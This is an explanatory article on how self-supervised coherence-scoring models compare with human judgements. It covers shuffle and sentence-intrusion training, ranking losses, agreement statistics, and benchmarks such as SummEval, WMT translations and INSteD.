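# Automatic coherence scoring of machine-generated text: how far self-supervised models agree with human readers

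## What coherence scoring is and how it is checked against readers

Automatic coherence scoring is a task in natural language processing. A coherence model takes a text and returns a number for how well its sentences fit together. Such programs date back to the 1990s, when they compared the vocabulary of neighbouring sentences. The task became more pressing once neural networks could write summaries, translations and stories whose sentences each read well but might not form a coherent whole. Many coherence models learn without human labels, from real documents and deliberately damaged copies of them. This training does not guarantee that the scores match what readers think, so researchers collect human judgements and measure the agreement.

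### What the word covers

A text is coherent when its sentences connect into a whole that a reader can follow. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) illustrates this with two short passages that both begin with Jane taking a train from Paris to Istanbul. In the first, the next sentence is that she had to attend a conference, which explains the trip. In the second, it is that she likes spinach, and readers look for a connection and probably give up.

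Local coherence concerns how nearby sentences connect. They may be linked by a relation such as cause or contrast, refer to the same people and things, or share a topic and its vocabulary. Global coherence concerns how the whole text is arranged, such as the plot of a story or the way an essay's premises support its claim. A text can be fine at the sentence level and still fail as a whole. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes generated passages that read fluently but contradict an earlier claim, reverse a cause and its effect, or drift between unrelated topics.

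*CoheSentia* (2023), a benchmark of machine-written texts with human coherence scores, uses a stricter definition of coherence, based on three conditions that the linguist Tanya Reinhart set out in 1980. Cohesion requires formal links between sentences, consistency requires each sentence to fit logically with the ones before it, and relevance requires the sentences to bear on the topic and the wider context. A text can easily be cohesive, full of pronouns and words like "therefore", and still make no sense. For this reason, *A Novel Computational and Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment* (2023) separates cohesion, which concerns surface forms, from coherence, which concerns overall meaning and flow.

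Coherence also differs from fluency and factual accuracy, and *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) measures them separately. Three experts rated summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail news articles, each summarised by a range of neural systems, from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Coherence meant that the summary builds from sentence to sentence into an organised body of information. Fluency meant the quality of the individual sentences, and relevance meant the choice of important content. Consistency meant that the source article supports what the summary states, whereas Reinhart's condition of the same name applies within a single text.

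The same system can be rated high on one quality and low on another, which a single score for "overall quality" would hide. Fast-abs-rl, which extracts sentences from the article and rewrites them, averaged 4.50 for fluency and 4.67 for consistency but only 2.38 for coherence. GPT-2, a general language model not trained for the task, had the second-lowest consistency of any system (3.40) but scored higher than most of them on coherence (3.63).

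Studies that use SummEval report different sizes for it. Fabbri and colleagues write of 16 models, but their table of ratings lists 17 systems, possibly because it includes a baseline that copies the opening of the article. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) reports 17 systems and 1,700 summaries. Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin (2021), in *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling*, count 16 systems and pair up the summaries of each article, which gives 12,000 pairs.

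### Why word overlap is not enough

The usual automatic score for summaries, ROUGE, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. To see what this misses, take an invented story of five sentences:

1. Marta inherited an old clock from her grandfather.
2. It had stopped working years before he died.
3. She took it to a repairer in the next town.
4. He found a broken spring and replaced it.
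5. Now the clock strikes every hour in her kitchen.

In the order 4, 2, 5, 1, 3 it becomes:

> He found a broken spring and replaced it. It had stopped working years before he died. Now the clock strikes every hour in her kitchen. Marta inherited an old clock from her grandfather. She took it to a repairer in the next town.

The scrambled story keeps every word of the original, so ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, gives it a perfect 1.0. ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of adjacent words. Of the 42 pairs in the original, 38 lie inside a sentence and scrambling leaves these intact, so the score is 0.90. A well-told version of the story in different words would score lower on both.

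*Rethinking Coherence Modeling* (Mohiuddin, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2020) rejects ROUGE as a coherence measure on these grounds. *DiscoScore* (2022) extends the criticism to newer metrics that compare meanings instead of words, because similarity to a reference does not target coherence either. Results from SummEval support this. Its 17 systems form 136 pairs, and guessing would put about 68 of them in the experts' order. The correlations that Fabbri and colleagues report imply that ROUGE-1 orders 85 pairs correctly for coherence, compared with 104 for consistency. For coherence, ROUGE-L, which looks for the longest shared word sequence, orders 73 correctly, and CHRF, the best of the overlap measures, orders 95. All of these measures used eleven reference summaries per article.

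Another problem is that the experts gave the original CNN/DailyMail reference summaries an average of 3.26 for coherence, well below the 4.16 for the baseline that copies the article's opening. Many of these references are bullet points joined end to end, so a system that matched them perfectly would produce rather incoherent summaries.

### Learning from damaged documents

The scrambled clock story is an example of the shuffle test, the field's most common exercise, which some papers call the permuted document task. A coherence model scores a document and a copy with its sentences reordered, and it succeeds if the original gets the higher score. Jurafsky and Martin credit the idea to Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata, who in 2005 also introduced the entity grid, a table of which people and things each sentence mentions. Training on such pairs is self-supervised, meaning that the labels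 come automatically from the shuffling. It is also easy to make many pairs, because five sentences have 119 wrong orders and longer documents have many more. The usual data are *Wall Street Journal* articles, and Mohiuddin and colleagues made 20 shuffled copies of each.

A model could learn about coherence from three faults in the scrambled story. "He" in the opening sentence refers to nobody yet. "The clock" comes before "an old clock", although English normally introduces a thing with "a" or "an" and returns to it with "the". The repair comes before the visit to the repairer. But a model could also get this pair right from the first word alone, by learning only that real documents seldom begin with "He".

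In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on the shuffle test for about ten minutes, and it reached 97.8% accuracy. Human readers scored 97.5% on a sample of 100 tests, so people can also see the difference being tested. But Laban and colleagues think the model had mostly learned to recognise shuffling, and they point out that much of what makes a text coherent has nothing to do with sentence order.

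Sentence intrusion instead replaces one sentence of a document with a sentence from another document. Suppose sentence 3 of the clock story is replaced with "The council closed the tower to visitors in March", from an article about a town clock. The story has not mentioned a council or a tower. The replacement also removes the repairer, so the "He" who later finds the broken spring seems to be the dead grandfather. A model that detected this problem with "He" would have learned something about reference across sentences.

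A model might learn to spot a sentence from another document by its topic or style rather than by its effect on coherence. To avoid this, the designers of one model described by Jurafsky and Martin took replacement sentences only from the same document. Shen, Mistica and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Document Coherence Modelling*, take them from a similar document instead, and never replace the opening sentence because readers need it for context. The model must detect whether a document contains an intruder sentence and, if so, identify it.

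Neither exercise covers every kind of incoherence. For example, if sentence 5 read "The clock has never once stopped", it would contradict sentence 2 without changing the order or topic. Liu and colleagues observe that tests of coherence metrics have concentrated on ordering and topic, and have covered contradiction and reversed causes less systematically.

### The pairwise ranking loss

To turn such pairs into training, researchers need a loss, a quantity that shrinks as the model improves. For pairwise ranking it is

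loss = max(0, margin − score of original + score of damaged copy)

where the margin is a gap that the researchers choose in advance. Let the margin be 1, and suppose the model gives the clock story 2.3 and the scrambled copy 1.8. The order is right but the gap is only 0.5, so the loss is 1 − 2.3 + 1.8 = 0.5, and training pushes the scores further apart. If the copy had scored 0.9, the sum would be −0.4, the loss would be zero, and the pair would have no further effect. If the model had the order wrong, with 0.4 for the original and 1.2 for the copy, the loss would be 1.8. (Contrastive training sets the original against several damaged texts at once.)

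This formula uses only the difference between the two scores in a pair. Suppose a model gives one document 5 and its shuffled copy 3, and gives another document 2 and its shuffled copy 0. The loss is zero for both pairs, even though the shuffled copy of the first document scores higher than the intact version of the second. This never matters in the shuffle test, because the two texts in a pair always have the same words and length. It matters a great deal when someone uses the scores to compare two summaries by different systems, and Steen and Markert (2022), in *How to Find Strong Summary Coherence Measures?*, offer it as a reason why some models that do well on the shuffle test fail on summaries.

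### When the labels are wrong

The loss also relies on original texts being coherent and altered copies being less so. The first assumption is mostly safe for edited newspaper prose but much less safe for ordinary writing. *Discourse Coherence in the Wild* (2018) collected emails, forum posts and business reviews, and its expert raters put between 27% and 47% of them, depending on the source, in the lowest of three coherence classes. Training on those texts would mean treating many incoherent documents as coherent.

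The other half can fail too. Shuffling a weather report that gives one sentence to each region may do no harm at all. For intruder sentences there are figures, because Shen and colleagues showed each document in their Wikipedia test set to five crowd workers. Take the documents on which all five workers agreed. Of 1,396 originals, they called only 11 incoherent, and stray references or web addresses explained those. Of 581 documents with an intruder, they failed to find it in 404, nearly always because they judged the document coherent. (The paper's table prints 404 in the row for "incoherent" and 177 in the row for "coherent". Its human accuracy of 79.5% and its own breakdown of the workers' errors fit only if those two numbers are the other way round.)

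These unanimous cases are a selected group, so the failure rate of seven in ten does not apply to the whole set. Shen and colleagues examined 100 of the missed documents and found that 93 required fact-checking to expose the intruder. Those documents seem coherent to a reader who does not check the facts, but a model trained on their labels learns to give them low scores.

Even where the labels are right, the damage may differ from the faults that matter. *Discourse Coherence in the Wild* objects to shuffling because a randomly reordered document does not resemble the work of someone who tried to write coherently and failed.

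### Asking readers

Rating scales are the most common way to collect human judgements. Steen and Markert (2021) surveyed 58 summarisation papers with human evaluations in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, and found that 32 used scales but only 10 had people judge coherence. SummEval uses a five-point scale. *Discourse Coherence in the Wild* used a three-point scale and told raters to try to ignore grammar and spelling, which helps keep fluency out of the score.

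With forced choice, raters don't have to agree on what a "4" means. Jwalapuram and colleagues showed workers a prompt with two machine-written continuations and asked which was more coherent, with "neither" as a third option. The question still needs careful wording. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) asked raters in a single question which excerpt had better fluency, naturalness and coherence, and showed them only 35 words of each text. The paper acknowledges that this setup cannot measure coherence over longer stretches. Ranking extends the choice to more than two texts. Mohiuddin and colleagues, for example, had participants rank three translations of the same passage.

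Shen and colleagues asked workers for a more specific judgment by having them mark the one sentence that "creates an incoherence or break in the content flow", or choose "None of the above". This locates the break, but a worker can notice a break and still mark the wrong sentence. Many of the errors were off by one sentence.

Coherence ratings depend about as much on who gives them as on what the researchers ask. For the forum posts in *Discourse Coherence in the Wild*, agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect was 0.56 among experts and 0.11 among untrained workers. For SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues found a correlation close to zero between crowd and expert ratings. The experts disagreed a good deal at first and reached respectable agreement only after a second round, in which they re-examined the largest disagreements and could see each other's scores. Their final ratings are therefore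 not fully independent.

### Reading the agreement figures

The simplest measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a model puts in the same order as people do. Say readers rank four summaries A, B, C, D from best to worst, and a model ranks them A, C, B, D. The model orders five of the six pairs correctly, missing only B and C, so its accuracy is 83%, compared with 50% on average for random guessing.

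Kendall's tau uses the same pairs but subtracts the number wrong from the number right before dividing by the total. Here that is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. When there are no ties, tau is twice the accuracy minus one, so an accuracy of 83% and a tau of 0.67 describe the same performance. Tau runs from −1 to 1, with 0 expected from guessing.

Ties complicate this, and five-point ratings produce many of them. If readers had rated A and B equal, the model would have four pairs right, one wrong and one tied. Its accuracy would be 80% if the researchers dropped the tied pair and 67% if they counted it as a miss. Steen and Markert's study of coherence measures uses tau-b, a variant of Kendall's tau that adjusts the denominator for ties and here gives 3/√(5 × 6) = 0.55.

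Krippendorff's alpha usually measures agreement among the readers themselves. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Suppose two readers see the same ten pairs of texts, each with one text by a person and one by a machine, and choose the better text in each pair. They agree on eight pairs, and each chooses the human text five times. Observed disagreement is 0.20. Two answers drawn at random from the pool of twenty would differ with probability 0.53, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.53 = 0.62. For ratings, alpha can give more weight to a gap between 1 and 5 than to a gap between 4 and 5.

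Suppose instead that each reader chooses the human text nine times out of ten, and that they again agree on eight pairs. Random answers would now differ only 19% of the time, and alpha falls just below zero. For two options, Gwet's AC1 instead estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that went to one option. AC1 is the observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by one minus chance agreement. Here chance agreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and AC1 is (0.80 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.76.

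| How the answers fall | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly between human and machine text | 80% | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Nine in ten for the human text | 80% | −0.06 | 0.76 |

Mohiuddin and colleagues chose AC1 because their readers nearly always preferred the human translation, and the more familiar kappa statistic behaves badly on such data. The choice is defensible, but AC1 can be high even when a model does no analysis. If a model picks the human text every time without analysing it, and a reader picks it nine times in ten, their AC1 is 0.89 and their alpha is exactly zero.

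An agreement figure means little without the name of its statistic, and even identical figures can mislead. Mohiuddin and colleagues report an agreement of 0.84 for readers who preferred the human translation, and Jwalapuram and colleagues report the same figure for readers who compared machine-written continuations. The first is an AC1 on answers that mostly favored one option, while the second is an alpha computed after the researchers removed ties and pairs with low agreement.

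A high correlation is usually easier to get between the average scores of whole systems than between the scores of individual texts, because averaging cancels much of the noise. It is harder still to get among texts by one system (intra-system correlation). Steen and Markert's 2021 experiment shows how large the difference can be. Sixty crowd workers rated the coherence of 500 summaries on a seven-point scale, with three workers per summary, and agreement between them was poor (alpha 0.22). But when Steen and Markert split the judgements into two halves with no workers or documents in common, the average scores of the five sources (four systems and the human references) correlated at 0.96. Ranking the summaries instead of rating them raised alpha to 0.43, but the correlation only to 0.98.

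## Five shuffle-trained models tested on translations and summaries

Mohiuddin and colleagues trained five coherence models on shuffled *Wall Street Journal* articles, then used them to score machine translations and machine summaries. All the texts were news, so if a model failed, unfamiliar subject matter is unlikely to be the reason. The five models range from one based on a table of nouns to neural networks that compare whole sentences.

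### The entity grid and its neural versions

The oldest is the entity grid, which Barzilay and Lapata set out in *Modeling Local Coherence* (2008). It has a row for each sentence and a column for each person or thing. A cell records whether the entity is a subject (S), an object (O), present in some other role (X) or absent (–). Here is part of the grid for the clock story, counting pronouns as mentions:

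| Sentence | Marta | clock | grandfather | repairer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marta inherited an old clock from her grandfather. | S | O | X | – |
| 2. It had stopped working years before he died. | – | S | S | – |
| 3. She took it to a repairer in the next town. | S | O | – | X |
| 4. He found a broken spring and replaced it. | – | – | – | S |
| 5. Now the clock strikes every hour in her kitchen. | X | S | – | – |

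The model counts the steps from one role to the next down each column. Two consecutive roles can form 16 patterns, and the model represents the text by the share of steps that follow each pattern. This grid has 16 steps, and two of them (the grandfather's first and the repairer's third) go from X to S, so that pattern gets 2/16, or 0.125. A ranking algorithm then learns from original and shuffled documents which patterns are typical of the originals. The approach is based on Centering Theory, a linguistic account in which coherent writing keeps its important entities in prominent roles.

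The version that Mohiuddin and colleagues tested matches nouns and ignores pronouns. In the clock story, "clock" is then the only entity that appears in more than one sentence, and its column is O, –, –, –, S. In the scrambled copy (order 4, 2, 5, 1, 3), the column is –, –, S, O, –. The two sentences containing the noun are now adjacent, so by this measure the scrambled copy is better connected than the original. One invented story is weak evidence against a model trained on thousands of pairs, but sparse grids are a problem. On emails, forum posts and reviews, *Discourse Coherence in the Wild* found that the basic entity models often barely beat the baseline. A neural model that ignored sentence order did relatively well on the same texts, which suggests that finding the original order and judging coherence are different skills.

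Two of the other models keep the grid but replace the counting with a neural network. The neural entity grid, which Dat Tien Nguyen and Shafiq Joty introduced in 2017, turns each role into a vector and slides filters down the columns. Each filter responds to certain runs of roles, and the model combines the strongest responses into a score. This handles long runs better than counting does, because the number of patterns to count grows fourfold with every extra sentence. But the model's input still doesn't identify the entity in each column. *Coherence Modeling of Asynchronous Conversations* (Mohiuddin, Joty and Nguyen, 2018) introduced the lexicalised grid, which attaches the word to its role, so that "Obama" as a subject and "Obama" as an object have separate vectors.

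### The Transferable and Unified models

The Transferable model (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2019) scores pairs of adjacent sentences instead of using a grid. *A Cross-Domain Transferable Neural Coherence Model* assumes that a document's coherence is roughly the average coherence of these pairs. The model turns both sentences of a pair into vectors, and a small network scores the vectors together with their difference and product. It is trained to score the true next sentence above another sentence from the same document by a margin. For the clock story, it would learn to score sentence 1 followed by 2 above sentence 1 followed by 4. It never compares sentences that are further apart, so it would miss a contradiction between sentences 2 and 5. Xu and colleagues found one link to human judgement. For Wikipedia articles of regular length, the scores were significantly associated with the flag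 that marks an article as needing a rewrite.

*A Unified Neural Coherence Model* (Moon, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2019) describes a model with three components: a sentence encoder trained partly by predicting the words of each sentence, a layer that compares neighbouring sentences, and a layer that passes filters over the whole document to pick up its topics and recurring entities. The model scores every short window of sentences and adds up the scores.

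The Unified model also changes the ranking loss. When a damaged copy differs from the original in only one place, a fixed margin would penalise the model for giving equal scores to windows that are identical in both documents. Moon and colleagues therefore set the margin to zero for those windows.

These are the five models' results in Mohiuddin and colleagues' experiments. The first four columns of figures give pairwise accuracies in percent, and the last two give agreement with human readers, measured by AC1.

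| Model | Shuffled articles | One window shuffled | Human vs machine translation | The same, retrained | Abstractive summaries | Extractive summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity grid | 81.60 | 53.89 | 51.75 | 48.74 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Neural grid | 84.36 | 56.74 | 54.75 | 52.58 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Lexicalised grid | 88.51 | 58.21 | 49.34 | 56.84 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Transferable | 91.77 | 66.25 | 48.67 | 57.65 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
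| Unified | 93.19 | 67.29 | 43.36 | 77.35 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

On fully shuffled articles the models were right 82% to 93% of the time, and each newer design beat the one before. When the researchers reordered just three consecutive sentences in articles of more than ten sentences (second column), accuracy fell to between 54% and 67%.

### Translations

For the translation test, Mohiuddin and colleagues used 20,680 pairs from the 2017 and 2018 rounds of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Each pair contained a human reference translation and a machine translation of the same document, and a model was correct if it scored the reference higher. Accuracies ranged from 43% to 55%.

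The models' ranking on translations was almost the reverse of their ranking on shuffled articles. Of the ten pairs of models, only one (entity grid and neural grid) has the same winner on both, which gives a Kendall's tau of −0.8. With only five models, chance would produce a tau at least this far from zero about one time in twelve, so this is weak evidence that skill on shuffled articles hurts performance on translations, and there is no sign that it helps.

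In *The Trouble with Machine Translation Coherence* (2016), Sim Smith, Aziz and Specia had tested older models on the same kind of task and explained why it is harder. A translation system keeps the sentences in their source order, so its output lacks the sudden jumps that shuffling creates. The faults are more likely to be wrong pronouns, poorly chosen connectives or inconsistent vocabulary. Sim Smith and colleagues also acknowledged that many machine translations may be coherent. When both translations in a pair are equally coherent, even a perfect model can only guess, because neither is the right answer.

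That could explain scores near 50%, but not the Unified model's 43%. A score that low over so many pairs suggests that the model systematically scored machine translations higher than human ones. One possible reason is repetition. Sim Smith and colleagues found that an entity stayed in the object role from one sentence to the next more often in machine translations than in human ones, which they took as a sign of a simpler style. A model that learned to give connected sentences higher scores might favor that style too, though Mohiuddin and colleagues did not test this.

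To check whether readers find the references more coherent, they had three participants rank 100 sets of three translations, each four sentences long. The participants consistently preferred the reference, but some of these choices were easy. In the paper's example, one candidate leaves Turkish words such as "Nesil" and "Sahitler" in the English text, so a reader could rank it last without considering how its sentences connect. The study therefore supports the claim that the references are better translations more strongly than the claim that they are more coherent.

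The models' agreement with these readers is also hard to interpret because it ranged only from 0.76 to 0.80, and differences that small can hardly separate a good model from a bad one. Mohiuddin and colleagues nevertheless call the entity grid's 0.80 good and describe the other four models as doing similarly poorly. The Unified model had the worst accuracy but came second in agreement, at 0.78, though the two measures need not match because the readers' passages were not the same as the test set.

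### Summaries

The first summary test used abstractive systems, which write new sentences instead of copying them from the article. Mohiuddin and colleagues took four system summaries of each of ten CNN/DailyMail articles and paired the summaries within each article, making 60 pairs. Two annotators chose the more coherent summary in each pair and agreed with each other at an AC1 of 0.78. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0.55 for the Transferable model to 0.71 for the entity grid and the lexicalised grid.

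The paper treats this as more evidence that success on shuffled text does not carry over, but 60 pairs are too few to support that. If the better summary came first in half the pairs, an AC1 of 0.71 means agreement on about 51 of the 60 pairs and 0.55 means about 46 or 47, so the best and worst models differ by roughly five pairs. For 60 independent pairs, the 95% margin of error around 0.55 would be about ±0.2, a range that includes 0.71. The real uncertainty is larger, because the six pairs for each article share the same four summaries and there were only ten articles. Taken at face value, the figures are also rather good, since 0.71 is not far below the agreement between the two annotators.

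The extractive test has better human data. Extractive systems build a summary from sentences in the source documents, in this case several articles per summary. The ratings came from Barzilay and Lapata's earlier work, in which 177 native English speakers rated summaries on a seven-point scale without seeing the sources. Each summary received about 23 ratings. The summaries came in 16 sets of six, five by systems and one by a person, which allows up to 240 pairs within sets.

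Here the two models that did best on shuffled articles did worst, with 0.38 for the Transferable model and 0.35 for the Unified model, against 0.70 for the neural grid. On the same assumption as before, 0.70 corresponds to agreement on 85% of pairs and 0.35 to about 68%. Chance is less likely to explain a gap this large, even with only 16 sets. The grids may suit this material because a summary assembled from several articles can jump abruptly from one set of people and things to another, and a grid records those jumps.

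The Unified model's scoring method may also have hurt its results. It adds up the scores of a summary's windows, and a summary with more sentences has more windows. This makes no difference in the shuffle test, but it can raise or lower a summary's total for reasons unrelated to coherence. Summing can't be the whole explanation, since the Transferable model averages its scores and did almost as badly.

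### Retraining on translations

Mohiuddin and colleagues then retrained the models on 28,985 pairs from the 2011 to 2015 rounds of WMT, treating the human translation as coherent and the system's as incoherent. On the same 20,680 test pairs as before, the Unified model rose from 43.36% to 77.35%. The lexicalised grid and the Transferable model improved by seven to nine points, and the two simpler grids got slightly worse. They also retrained the models on dialogue, with poor results.

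Agreement with readers changed much less. The Unified model's agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.83, the highest of the five, and the lexicalised grid's also improved. The Transferable model's agreement fell from 0.77 to 0.75 even though its accuracy had risen by nine points.

The paper suggests that the Unified model's gain comes from the margin that switches off for matching windows and from training the encoder to predict words. The margin explanation seems doubtful because a person and a machine rarely translate several sentences in exactly the same words, so nearly every window differs and the margin works like an ordinary one. Word prediction is more plausible, but it trains the encoder on the wording of individual sentences, and a model can exploit wording without learning how sentences connect.

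In this training data, human translators wrote every coherent text and machines wrote every incoherent one, so a model that learned only to recognise human translation would fit the labels as well as one that learned coherence. Xu and colleagues avoided cues from style by taking their damaged examples from within a single document, but two translations of the same document can still differ a good deal in style.

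Chichirau, van Noord and Toral (2023), in *Automatic Discrimination of Human and Neural Machine Translation in Multilingual Scenarios*, trained classifiers to tell human translations from Google's. Given a single English sentence translated from German, without context, their classifier was right 65.6% of the time. To label a whole document, they classified each sentence separately and took a majority vote. This was right 68.5% of the time after training on translations from German, and 75.6% when translations from Russian and Chinese were added. The vote uses only the wording of individual sentences, with no information about how they relate to one another, but the higher score is close to the Unified model's 77.35%.

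The comparison is loose because the translation systems and the test data differ. The classifiers also had to label each document by itself, whereas the Unified model only had to pick the human translation out of two, which is usually easier. That makes it more plausible that a model could reach 77% while ignoring coherence. When Chichirau and colleagues fine-tuned the classifiers on complete documents, accuracy rose to 81.1% and 87.0%. Some of that gain could come from connections between sentences, or from weighing all the evidence together instead of counting votes.

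They also found that signs of machine translation vary from system to system. The classifier trained on Google's output fell from 65.6% to 57.4% on translations by DeepL, and some classifiers did worse than chance on the weakest WMT systems. A model that has learned to judge coherence should lose less accuracy when the translation system changes, and it should also do better on other kinds of text. Mohiuddin and colleagues report results for the retrained Unified model only on translations from the same competition and did not test it on summaries, so the jump to 77% can't be credited to coherence.

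### Whether quality ratings register coherence

All of this takes human judgement as the standard. For translation, that standard is usually ratings of overall quality, which researchers use to check new automatic metrics. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) tested whether such ratings change when a document stops being consistent.

They took 23 English documents, each with Korean translations by nine systems and one human translator, and built a mixed version of each by picking the translation of every segment (a sentence or a paragraph) at random from the ten. The segments stayed in their original order, and every translator contributed at least one. Korean marks the level of politeness on the final verb of a sentence, and one mixed social-media post shifts from plain to formal to informally polite within three sentences. Terminology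 and the forms of names also vary. The content and the order of events stay the same, so the mixed versions contain only one specific kind of incoherence.

Readers can detect when a passage mixes the work of different translators. Three raters saw 102 pairs of passages, one by a single translator and one that mixed translators, and chose the passage that read as the work of one consistent translator. They were right 87.3% of the time.

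In the main study, ten professional translators followed a standard WMT procedure. They saw the whole document, marked errors as minor or major, and gave each segment a score from 0 to 100. The document's score is the average of its segment scores. The translators had instructions to lower the score for inconsistent terminology or politeness, but documents by a single translator still averaged 86.1, compared with 86.9 for documents that mixed translators.

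Kim and colleagues used an equivalence test, which requires showing that the difference is smaller than a margin set in advance, in this case three points. That margin is fairly generous when the best and worst systems are only about 12 points apart, but it hardly affects the conclusion. In the paired comparison, the mixed documents scored 1.0 point higher, with a 90% interval from 0.04 lower to 2.05 higher, so any penalty is probably very small. The evidence that the ranking of systems stays the same is weaker. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.78, but its confidence interval extends down to 0.54, below the researchers' preset minimum of 0.667.

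The paper also reports equivalence for 14 automatic metrics. Six of these score each segment separately, so they could not detect the mixture. The other eight work at document level, though at least one cut off most of the text because of its input limit. The most informative is FALCON, which prompts GPT-4.1 with the full document and nine criteria about discourse. Its average scores for the two conditions differed by 0.04 points. Two document-level versions of the metric MetricX met an equivalence margin of 3 but would have failed the 0.5 margin used for the sentence-level versions.

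A metric can therefore agree closely with these ratings without measuring consistency across a document. Penalising a change of politeness halfway through would not improve a metric's agreement with the human scores, and might reduce it. All the metrics that Kim and colleagues compared with the human ranking of systems agreed with it more closely on mixed documents. For chrF, which counts shared character sequences, tau rose from 0.67 to 0.89, although such figures are noisy with nine systems.

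These results cover one language pair and one rating procedure, and they don't show that raters would overlook a contradiction or a wrong pronoun. They also concern scores for general quality, whereas SummEval's experts rated coherence separately and Mohiuddin and colleagues asked participants to rank translations for coherence. The results therefore don't discredit either of those standards. The 87.3% figure suggests that a direct question about consistency can reveal what the quality scores missed.

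Mixed documents could also help show what the retrained Unified model learned. WMT has many systems' translations of each document, so researchers could build mixed English versions from machine output alone. A model that had learned about consistency should score a single system's translation higher than a mixed one, and recognising human translation would not help it tell the two apart.

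## Finding an intruder sentence: models compared with readers

Sentence intrusion disrupts a text at one known place, rather than throughout as shuffling does. Researchers can therefore ask models and people whether the same text contains a sentence that doesn't belong and, if so, which one. Shen and colleagues did this on a large scale with INSteD, a collection of about 179,000 short English documents, nearly half of which contain an intruder. On the Wikipedia part, their best model beat crowd workers by 15 percentage points, though much of that lead probably has little to do with coherence.

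### Building INSteD

The documents are the opening sections of Wikipedia articles and the first sentences of CNN news stories. They run from three to eight sentences, with an average of five. To get intruders that fit the topic, Shen and colleagues took these steps for each document they wanted to damage:

1. They retrieved the ten most similar documents from the same source, comparing words and word pairs and giving rare ones more weight.
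2. They chose a sentence to remove at random, but never the opening one.
3. They took one random sentence, again not an opening one, from each of the ten similar documents as a candidate replacement.
4. They dropped any candidate whose wording was too close to the removed sentence (a similarity of 0.6 or more, where 1 is identical).
5. They tried the remaining candidates in the document and checked which ones a fine-tuned XLNet-Large, a pretrained language model, found hard to detect. If there were any, they picked one of those at random, and otherwise they picked from all the candidates.

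One of the resulting documents introduces Mark Ferguson, an Irish handballer born in 1990 who plays in Dublin. The next sentence, which begins "It is a twelve time Asian Champion", is still about handball, but "It" has nothing to refer to. The text then returns to Ferguson's university team.

The fourth step is needed because swapping in a near-identical sentence tends to create a factual error rather than a break in the text. If the original describes a book as the second novel in a trilogy and the replacement calls it the first, only someone who knows the books would notice the error. The fifth step may partly undo this because it favors intruders that are hard for XLNet to detect. These can include replacements that cause no visible break, so the step can bring back some intruders that no reader could notice.

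Shen and colleagues checked 100 of the damaged Wikipedia documents by hand. In 58, the intruder broke the flow of information, as in the handball example. In 26, it created a logical impossibility, such as a painter born in 1954 who attended art school in 1947. In 35, it made the text factually wrong. These categories overlap, but 27 documents had only a factual error. One factual example places the 37-floor Newport Tower on the beachfront on Collins Avenue. The tower is in Jersey City and Collins Avenue is in Miami Beach, but a reader who didn't know this would find the passage coherent.

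XLNet was also tested on single sentences, without the document around them, to check whether intruders look odd by themselves. Its accuracy on Wikipedia was 55.4%, compared with 55.1% for always answering "no intruder", so a model does need the surrounding text. The test doesn't show what the model uses that text for.

### The scores

In the main experiment, a model reads each sentence except the first together with the whole document and decides whether that sentence is the intruder. One of the two measures, document accuracy, is lenient because a model gets credit for a document with an intruder if it flags any sentence, even the wrong one. A model gets credit for an original document if it flags none.

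The sentence-level measure, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that are intruders) with recall (the share of intruders that the model flags). It is twice their product divided by their sum. On Wikipedia, the best model, ALBERT-xxLarge, had a precision of 79.7% and a recall of 64.9%, for an F1 of 71.5%. A model that never flags anything has an F1 of zero, although its document accuracy is above 50%.

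Each cell below gives document accuracy and then F1, both in percent.

| | Wikipedia, trained on Wikipedia | CNN, trained on CNN | Wikipedia, trained on CNN | CNN, trained on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no intruder" | 57.3 / 0.0 | 50.6 / 0.0 | 57.3 / 0.0 | 50.6 / 0.0 |
| BERT-Large | 67.0 / 39.6 | 82.4 / 74.8 | 64.0 / 29.1 | 61.5 / 35.9 |
| XLNet-Large | 72.9 / 55.4 | 96.9 / 95.0 | 62.8 / 22.2 | 80.7 / 73.8 |
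| RoBERTa-Large | 76.1 / 59.8 | 96.0 / 94.5 | 63.7 / 24.6 | 88.3 / 83.5 |
| ALBERT-xxLarge | 81.7 / 71.5 | 96.9 / 95.9 | 66.6 / 33.2 | 89.1 / 86.7 |

The crowd workers reached 66.6% accuracy and an F1 of 35.9% on Wikipedia. Their accuracy was only nine points higher than always answering "no intruder" would give, and it equalled that of ALBERT when trained on CNN. The only human figures for CNN, 74.0% accuracy and an F1 of 57.8%, come from one member of the research team, who labelled 100 documents.

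People are better at finding some other kinds of intruder. Shen and colleagues also tested ALBERT on an older, easier Wikipedia set, which Mingda Chen, Zewei Chu and Kevin Gimpel published in 2019. ALBERT reached 96.8%, and a native speaker who labelled 50 documents reached 98.0%. The model outperforms people only on INSteD, where the intruders come from similar documents and have passed the filter for difficulty.

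### Where the model's lead comes from

All five workers gave the same answer on 1,977 of the Wikipedia documents, roughly a quarter of the test set. On these, ALBERT's accuracy was 85.9% and the workers' was 79.5%. Shen and colleagues counted the documents that only ALBERT got right, those that only the workers got right, and those that both got wrong. The first row here is calculated from those counts by subtraction.

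| | Documents with an intruder | Original documents |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 170 | 1,312 |
| Only the readers right | 7 | 73 |
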